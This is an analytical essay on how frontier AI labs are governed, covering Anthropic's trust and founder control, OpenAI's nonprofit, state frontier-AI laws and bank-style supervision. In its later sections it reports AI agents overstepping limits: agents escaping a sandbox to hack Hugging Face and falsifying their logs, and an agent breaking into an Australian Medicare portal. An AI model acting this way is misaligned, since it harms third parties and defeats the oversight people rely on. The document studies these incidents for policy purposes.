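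Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, had told Nolan after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay was more deliberate than those pauses, but the company set its own standard for resuming and will judge whether it has met that standard.

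## Can a different corporate structure hold a lab to its mission?

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was its chief executive's own choice. Corporate structure matters more when a chief executive wants to go ahead and someone else at the lab thinks it unsafe. That person needs the legal power to overrule the chief executive and enough information to know when to use it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power in November 2023 but could not use it without losing nearly all the company's staff. OpenAI has since restructured, and Anthropic has put a different structure into practice.

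### Control by a nonprofit

A charity can control a business by appointing its directors, as OpenAI's nonprofit still does. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that the nonprofit can also veto major transactions. Investors cannot remove the nonprofit's directors, who choose their own successors. If those directors neglect the mission, usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue them.

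A charity stops being a check on the company it controls if the charity's directors come to see things as the company does. At OpenAI, the two boards still have mostly the same members.

Research on foundation-owned European companies, such as the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, is more encouraging. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews studies which found that these companies make good profits and suggested that they are better able to keep to their founders' aims. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers but still think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI has little of that separation. The comparison is also limited because few of these companies depend on a small group of researchers whom any competitor would hire immediately.

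### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's 2021 charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) compared copies of the charter and found that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Either phrase would give a judge little help in deciding whether a release was safe.

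The form mostly permits directors to balance the mission against profit. Courts do not second-guess how directors do this if they have taken care and have no conflict of interest. Directors of ordinary companies already have much the same protection, so some scholars think the form adds almost nothing. Very few lawsuits have tested it.

Only shareholders can sue over a neglected purpose, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it much easier to sue. At the offering price, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A campaign group with a rich donor could now go to court, though it would still have to overcome the judges' deference to directors.

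At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit, but Delaware does not require it to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. A company can also give up its benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI, which began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, did so in 2024.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

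Anthropic announced an additional check in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. It conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit form lets directors consider the public interest but leaves them accountable only to stockholders. The Trust was to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and it must receive notice of certain major changes to the business. Anthropic did not expect the Trust to interfere in everyday commercial decisions. It intended the Trust for extreme events, and to ensure that the company's leaders did not put being first to market ahead of checking a model for catastrophic risks.

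The trustees cannot fire the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, so the Trust's power depends on how many seats it fills.

Anthropic promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concludes from the charter that the Trust would gain the right to elect three of the five directors in November 2024. But Anthropic did not announce that the Trust had appointed a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board. The majority ended 38 days later when Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned, leaving three directors from the Trust and three elected by stockholders, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the appointments.

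Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described the charter then in force. The charter gave the Trust four of seven seats but let the chief executive break ties, so the Trust's three directors could not have won a vote against the other three while the seat was empty. Anthropic met its four-year deadline, but the Trust's directors held a majority for only a few weeks of the Trust's first three years.

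The Trust has also had little formal say over safety policy. The board had to consult the trustees before changing the policy but did not need their consent, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In February 2026, two months before directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board, the board removed the policy's implied promise to pause.

The trustees' expertise is another concern. Two of the original trustees had worked on AI safety: Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Both have left the Trust. In mid-2026 Kingston counted three trustees, from global health, foreign policy and central banking, and thought them better equipped to judge economic disruption than loss of control over AI. That count omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar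 whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised the company, describes three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as the stakes grew.

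Fried and Reiter call the last route a "kill switch", since stockholders can use it to end the Trust and remove its directors. Investors would be most tempted to do so after the Trust had made an expensive decision for safety, which is the situation Anthropic created it for. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that some charter changes also needed the votes of 75 per cent of the board. But loops saw no way to override the Trust in the later charter, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Because that agreement was not public, outsiders could not tell how many investors an override would take. This was already the main complaint of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which warned that the agreement might leave the trustees without real power even if nobody intended it.

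It is easier to punish the trustees for doing too much than for doing too little. The company can sue them, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not those who allowed an unsafe and profitable strategy.

### The share offering of 2026

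Anthropic's share offering protected the company from outside investors mainly by giving more power to its founders. The seven co-founders control Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can settle most questions put to shareholders. Their control does not shrink if they sell their own shares.

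When trading began on 19 November 2026, the Trust's one share still elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reported that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, who can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The article also predicted that the founders would control that committee. Other accounts of the filing do not mention this condition. If Head Topics is right, the Trust needs the founders' cooperation to get the fourth vote that would let its directors overrule them.

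Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that helps choose the board's members. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, but it exempts "controlled" companies. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. So an arrangement meant to make the board independent has allowed the company to put a founder on this committee.

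One argument for founder control is that public investors cannot force a sale of the company or vote out the founders' directors because a delay has cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the seven people who share power at Anthropic with Musk, who holds it alone at SpaceX. After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But a structure that relies on the founders to keep this promise gives little protection if they change their minds, and they might well do so together, since they have all worked together since leaving OpenAI.

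Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reported that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. That $69.8 billion is about four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering, so it could afford a pause of several months. A much longer pause would put the later payments at risk, regardless of who sat on the board.

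### An ordinary subsidiary

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. No trust or charity sits above the lab, so Alphabet's managers can replace its leaders or change its aims. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal status after Google bought their company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

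A subsidiary has practical advantages. Alphabet earns most of its money elsewhere and owns its data centres, so it could pay for a long delay, and no supplier could halt its lab's work as Microsoft could have halted OpenAI's. Alphabet could also rebuild a research team more easily than a start-up could. But nobody at Alphabet has the job of putting the lab's mission ahead of Alphabet's profits, and the lab's chief executive would have to persuade Alphabet to accept a delay.

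### Controls beneath the board

A lab can make its board less dependent on managers for information by setting up a safety committee, a small group of directors who follow the lab's risks closely for the rest of the board. The committee may only advise, or it may have the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's does. In October 2026, Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust, not the founders, fills both seats, though neither man made his career in AI. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI companies to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law would stop a lab from quietly abolishing its committee, but it would not give the members more time or knowledge.

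Banks divide responsibility for risk in a way that labs could copy. The teams that build and release a model would be responsible for its risks. A separate risk team would set limits and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors would check whether both groups had followed the lab's policies, and would report to the board instead of the chief executive. The board would also have to control the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, since an auditor whom the chief executive can dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

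Auditors of this kind might have helped OpenAI's directors explain themselves in 2023, since an audit report could have set out the facts without exposing the people who had complained. This argument rests only on how such auditors are meant to work. Many banks had such controls before the 2008 financial crisis, which is a reason for caution.

Staff may notice a problem before any auditor does. A protected channel lets them report it to the board or an outside body without going through their managers, and the company is forbidden to punish them for it. Other contracts can undermine this protection by penalising staff who speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company.

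Experts already agreed on many good practices before the OpenAI crisis. In a survey published in May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 specialists from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. Fifty-one replied. Of these, 98 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should:

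- assess risks before deploying a model
- test models for dangerous capabilities
- let third parties audit their models
- restrict how people use the models, for safety
- carry out red-team tests

At that level of agreement, at most one or two respondents did not agree with each practice. But the researchers chose whom to ask, more than two-fifths of those people did not reply, and some respondents worked for the labs in question. The survey is good evidence of what these experts wanted labs to do, but no evidence that the practices work. The five practices also do not specify who should be able to overrule a chief executive who ignores a bad test result.

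### Amoral drift and its critics

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their explanation, a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even people who dislike the plan sell. Expecting this, directors who want to keep control adopt the profitable policy before any bidder appears.

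In December 2023 the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies, and Board Agenda reported his view that even a creative structure would struggle to contain the profit motive. The original mechanism hardly fits the two labs, since no bidder can win control of Anthropic or OpenAI by buying shares on the market. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore attributes the pressure to employees and suppliers who own equity and can leave. This explanation fits OpenAI's crisis well, but it rests largely on that one case, and the chapter acknowledges that its account of the case is partly speculation.

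Fried and Reiter accept that the people who guard a company's mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the result they opposed.

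Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly wiped out the investors and several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. The comparison is useful, but the sample is tiny because only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever had such guardians, according to Fortune (2026). No one has established that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter are right that Anthropic's kill switch makes a sudden confrontation less likely, but it also gives the trustees a reason to avoid any decision that investors would hate.

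### The designs compared

| Design | Formal power | Information | Independence | If most staff threaten to leave | Basis for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | Appoints the company's directors and can halt releases | Comes mostly from the company | Two boards with mostly the same members | The board gave way in 2023 | One crisis, before the restructuring |
| Public benefit corporation alone | Directors may put the mission ahead of profit | A statement to stockholders every two years | Adds none | Adds no protection | Legal text, with very few lawsuits |
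| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Elects four of seven directors, one perhaps only with the founders' consent | Notice of major changes, and consultation on safety policy | No financial stake, but stockholders can end the Trust | Probably as exposed as OpenAI's board | Record of appointments, otherwise design |
| Ordinary subsidiary (Google DeepMind) | The parent decides | The parent can demand what it wants | None from the parent | The parent has money and computers to rebuild | Design |
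| Board safety committee | From advice to stopping a release | Reports from managers and auditors | Varies with who appoints its members | No better placed than the board | Testimony about delays at OpenAI |
| Internal audit | None, but reports to the board | Direct access to records and staff | Depends on who can dismiss the auditor | Gives the board evidence to show staff | Design, and mixed experience in banking |

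None of the structures deals directly with mass resignation. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the staff followed him out, Anthropic's charter would help the directors no more than OpenAI's bylaws helped its board. Anthropic's listing may somewhat affect whether employees would leave. OpenAI's staff in 2023 depended on a private share sale, whereas Anthropic's can sell on the open market once restrictions expire, and most expire within 180 days. They could still lose a great deal if the share price fell.

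*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that a lab could change employees' incentives by granting them shares whose number depends on whether it meets safety goals over three years. An outside referee, such as Anthropic's Trust, would measure safety under this proposal, because a board that had drifted from the lab's mission could manipulate the result. Three years may be too short, since a researcher could collect the shares long before their work caused any harm.

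The chapter's other idea is to pay staff and suppliers in cash raised by selling unusual kinds of debt. Some bonds would not need repaying if the company met its social goals. Other debt would carry low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the holdings of everyone who had pushed them to do so. According to the chapter, private start-ups would probably struggle to find enough buyers, because they cannot sell to the ordinary investors who might accept a lower return for a good cause. Anthropic can now sell to those investors, having raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, but its computing commitments alone are 11 times that sum.

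Even a successful scheme would bind only the lab that adopted it. Employees who doubted that AI was dangerous could move to a competitor with fewer conditions on their pay, and investors could move their money there too.

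## What would outside oversight of a lab's governance require?

Rules that bind every lab have to be set and enforced from outside the labs. The enforcing authority would need information that a company cannot filter, access to its models, records and staff, legal standing to act, sanctions large enough to matter, and independence from the company. OpenAI's directors lacked most of these in 2023, even though they governed the company from inside.

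### Information and access

Most of what an authority can learn about a lab comes from the lab itself. Officials can measure a company against the promises in its published safety framework, but the framework does not show whether the company kept them. An incident report reveals more, but the company must first notice the incident and decide that it meets the legal definition.

Staff and victims can supply information without management's approval. A whistleblower law has to override contracts like those OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until 2024. Victims are easier to overlook as a source. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An authority that relied only on labs for information would have learned of the attack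 late.

External auditors can compare a lab's account with its records, but they usually come once a year and review past decisions. Resident examiners, who work inside a company all year, could question a decision before managers make it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) welcomes these promises but points out that such evaluators can only look and warn.

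They also want labs to write a record before each important decision, naming who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An examiner could then see whether managers had overruled a warning, and managers could not change the account of the decision after an accident.

Full access does not guarantee that anyone will understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, and an outside examiner might have missed that significance too.

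### Legal standing and sanctions

An authority needs a law that lets it act before anyone is hurt. Florida's attorney general has tried to act without a statute on frontier models by asking a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge would have to base such an order on laws written for other purposes.

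Licensing is more direct because the company must satisfy the authority before it goes ahead, whereas under most other laws the authority must prove a violation afterwards. But the authority still needs a reliable way to test whether a model is dangerous.

Fines work only if they are large compared with what a company gains by breaking the rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its full duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company.

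An authority could also delay a release or halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short, published list of actions that an outside supervisor could stop: starting a training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment. A lab would then know in advance which actions might lead to intervention.

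### Independence and the fitness of directors

An overseer who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and both firms collapsed after Andersen signed Enron's accounts. American regulators let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues use both cases to argue that labs should pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ the examiners. No lab could then dismiss its examiner or cut their pay.

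An outside authority might also examine the people who govern a lab. Bank supervisors in Britain and the euro area assess whether the directors of large banks are competent, honest, free of serious conflicts of interest, and able to give the job enough time. American bank regulators can remove a director for serious misconduct.

A similar test for labs would address some of the complaints about OpenAI's current directors, several of whom have business ties to the company. In 2023 it would have given an authority a reason to look into the accusations against Altman. But a government could use the test to keep out people it disliked, so the criteria would have to be narrow, and a court would need the power to review each refusal.

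### How far does the comparison with banks go?

Bank supervision combines all of these requirements. Examiners work inside the largest banks and can demand records and interviews. Their pay comes from the state or a levy on the industry. A supervisor usually begins with a question and can move on to a warning, then an order. It can block a dividend, make a bank raise more capital or, as a last resort, withdraw its licence. Supervisors use the milder measures far more often, but these work partly because banks know harsher ones may follow.

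A supervisor must also be willing to use its strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. It had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers, so the case is evidence that the law was too weak as well as that the regulator was too cautious.

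American bank supervision began with an agreement among banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread about them, published what it found and expelled those that failed the examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues want oversight of labs to begin the same way, with a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop them. A law would come later. A contract would be quicker to put in place than a statute, but a lab that disliked a decision could let the contract lapse, and a competitor that never signed could carry on.

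The comparison is weakest on measurement. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with its likely losses, using accounting rules that regulators have refined through many failures. No comparable figure shows how dangerous a model is. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long a lab took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking fell further behind, that would be a useful warning. But they accept that the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

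Supervisors of AI would also have less time to act. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. An exchange of letters would be too slow to stop such an attack, so a lab's systems would need limits that take effect automatically.

Authorities also have remedies for a failed bank that they would lack for a lab. They can sell the bank or wind it down while protecting depositors, but they could not run a lab whose researchers had left, or recall a model whose weights anyone could download. Banks rely on the state for deposit insurance and emergency loans, which gives supervisors influence they would not have over a lab.

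### Competing designs

In a 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a fairly conventional regulator. Government, industry and outside experts would develop safety standards, including risk assessments, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release. Labs would register and report so that officials could see what they were doing. An authority would enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development.

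In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how specific such standards should be. A regulator could set a rule, such as requiring a particular test for dangerous capabilities, or a principle, such as a general duty to make models safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce, but they soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting mostly with principles under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improved.

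Their proposal assumes that labs are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Close supervision is therefore essential. Without it, a lab could decide for itself what "safe and secure" meant, much as it does under a voluntary framework. California's SB 53 comes close to that weaker version, because companies write their own frameworks and no examiner supervises them.

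Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company instead of the model is partly compatible with this, because principles suit a company whose models change every few weeks.

Ball (2025) also doubts that a single government regulator could keep up. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify labs that choose to join. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The private bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

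Competition among certifiers might produce better tests than a single agency would. But labs would have a reason to prefer an undemanding certifier, so the government would still need to be able to recognise a bad one. The legal protection would also prevent some victims from suing. It would not have covered the hacks of 2026, because OpenAI's own tests caused them, and labs would still have a financial reason to prevent such accidents.

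California has adopted a milder version of private certification. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their judgement. The laws do not require labs to be audited, although an audit may reduce a lab's liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to move some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside the labs, which would make California's system more like bank supervision.

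### Cost, capture, open models and politics

Andrew Ng suspected that large companies favour strict rules because the rules burden competitors. That suspicion came up again in June 2026, when OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, as well as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and self-interest. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold largely answers this objection for start-ups, but it does less for a company just above the threshold, which must meet the same duties as Google.

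Capture is harder to prevent. Examiners would depend on the labs for information and technical knowledge, and many might hope to work for one later. Paying them from a common fund would remove only the most obvious conflict of interest. Rotating examiners between companies and publishing the reasons for their decisions would help, though rotation would reduce the familiarity that makes a resident examiner useful.

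An authority would have to act on open models before their release, because anyone can then download the weights and no company controls every copy. Ball notes that malicious users can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. But blocking a release would sacrifice the model's benefits for research and competition, and it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar one. The Decoder points out that mandatory American reviews might shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market, which would also benefit American labs.

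The most serious objection is that a government could use its powers against companies it disliked. The Decoder cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that the US government will pressure a lab to get what it wants. An authority that could withhold a licence or reject a director would have much stronger means of applying pressure. Written criteria, published reasons and quick appeals to a court would reduce this risk, but they would slow the authority in an emergency. The risk remains without a proper oversight law, because officials can use broader powers such as export control.

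### Models that never leave the lab

Many proposals from 2023 focused on the public release of models, but a lab's own researchers usually use its best models first, often for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and argues that some advanced models may never be released. Internal models can have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's systems. A lab may also use them to write code and conduct AI research. A model that secretly pursued its own aims could then influence its successors before any outsider knew it existed.

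The incidents of 2026 support their concern. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a government test just before release would have come too late. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent hacking to measure what its models could do.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include use inside a company. California's SB 53 later ruled out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. A lab that keeps a model in-house therefore doesn't have to publish the report on the model's risks and tests that the law requires at deployment.

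The law has separate rules for internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages the risk that an internal model escapes its controls. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is more than most laws require, but three months is a long time in AI development, and the company writes the summary itself.

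Stix and colleagues propose that labs test models for deception before using them internally, limit who can use them and share key information with government. Regulators of dangerous pathogens and new chemicals already impose duties before a product reaches the market. A duty on labs could apply only when they start a very large training run, give many employees a new model or connect their AI agents to the internet. This narrower duty would address the objection that reviewing every experiment would paralyse research.

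### From SB 1047 to three state laws

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was stronger than anything an American state has enacted since. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to hire an auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut such a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for more than training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

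In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53, which put those recommendations into law, as a weaker sequel to the vetoed bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025 even though it kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the lighter duties probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

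New York and Illinois followed with similar laws:

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Report of a critical incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report if lives are in immediate danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
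| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Emergency services office | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's law comes closest to creating a supervisor. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the law's new office can write rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay its costs, according to BillTrack50. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers, although an earlier version did.

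Illinois has the strongest provision on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which brings the law unusually close to corporate governance. The lab must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the lab chooses the auditor, and the act gives state officials a clear right only to the redacted report.

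All three states rely on their attorneys general to enforce their laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California lets protected employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical risks, though other employees can use the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 makes a lab's framework enforceable, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking it or making misleading statements about it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law. But a lab may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the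 law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its implied promise to pause.

The laws' most serious weakness is how they define a critical incident. California and Illinois count stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

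A California emergency services official told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That decision was debatable, because Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents falsified their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. New York's original text was broader and included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", as National Law Review quotes it. That might have covered the hack, but legislators replaced it before it took effect.

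OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to cover conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The proposal would fill a gap that OpenAI's own agents had revealed.

### The breach in Australia

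An earlier hack, which became public only in September 2026, tests these reporting duties more severely. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to obtain restricted data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delay from emails and messages released to parliament:

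- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email during a daily check.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw in the portal.
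- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told, nine days after the email.

OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the victim. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that OpenAI's disclosure policy puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security is a good reason to delay telling the public about a flaw that others could exploit, but a poor reason to delay warning the organisation that has to fix it.

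Neither California's law nor Illinois's would have required OpenAI to report the breach, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the breach had counted as a critical incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, Illinois's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's deadline on 27 August.

Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or victims. A useful reporting duty would cover unauthorised access even when nobody is hurt, and require the lab to warn the victim directly as soon as it had good evidence.

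OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, and shortening that delay would have required better monitoring rather than a deadline. The Australian government also lost time because the agency checked the inbox only once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had not detected the intrusion themselves. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

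### November 2023 under these laws

The three state laws would probably not have applied to OpenAI on 17 November 2023, even if they had been in force. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the computation needed to reach the laws' threshold. If OpenAI had already started training a model above the threshold, it would have had some duties. But California's penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was far below that. Microsoft's revenue would have counted only if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and Britain's competition authority later concluded that it did not.

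If the laws had covered OpenAI fully and Illinois's audits had already begun, OpenAI would have needed a published safety framework before the crisis. It didn't publish its first one until December. When it launched GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November, it would probably also have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. Musk's lawyers later alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review. If he did, the summary would have been missing or false, and the directors could have used that as evidence.

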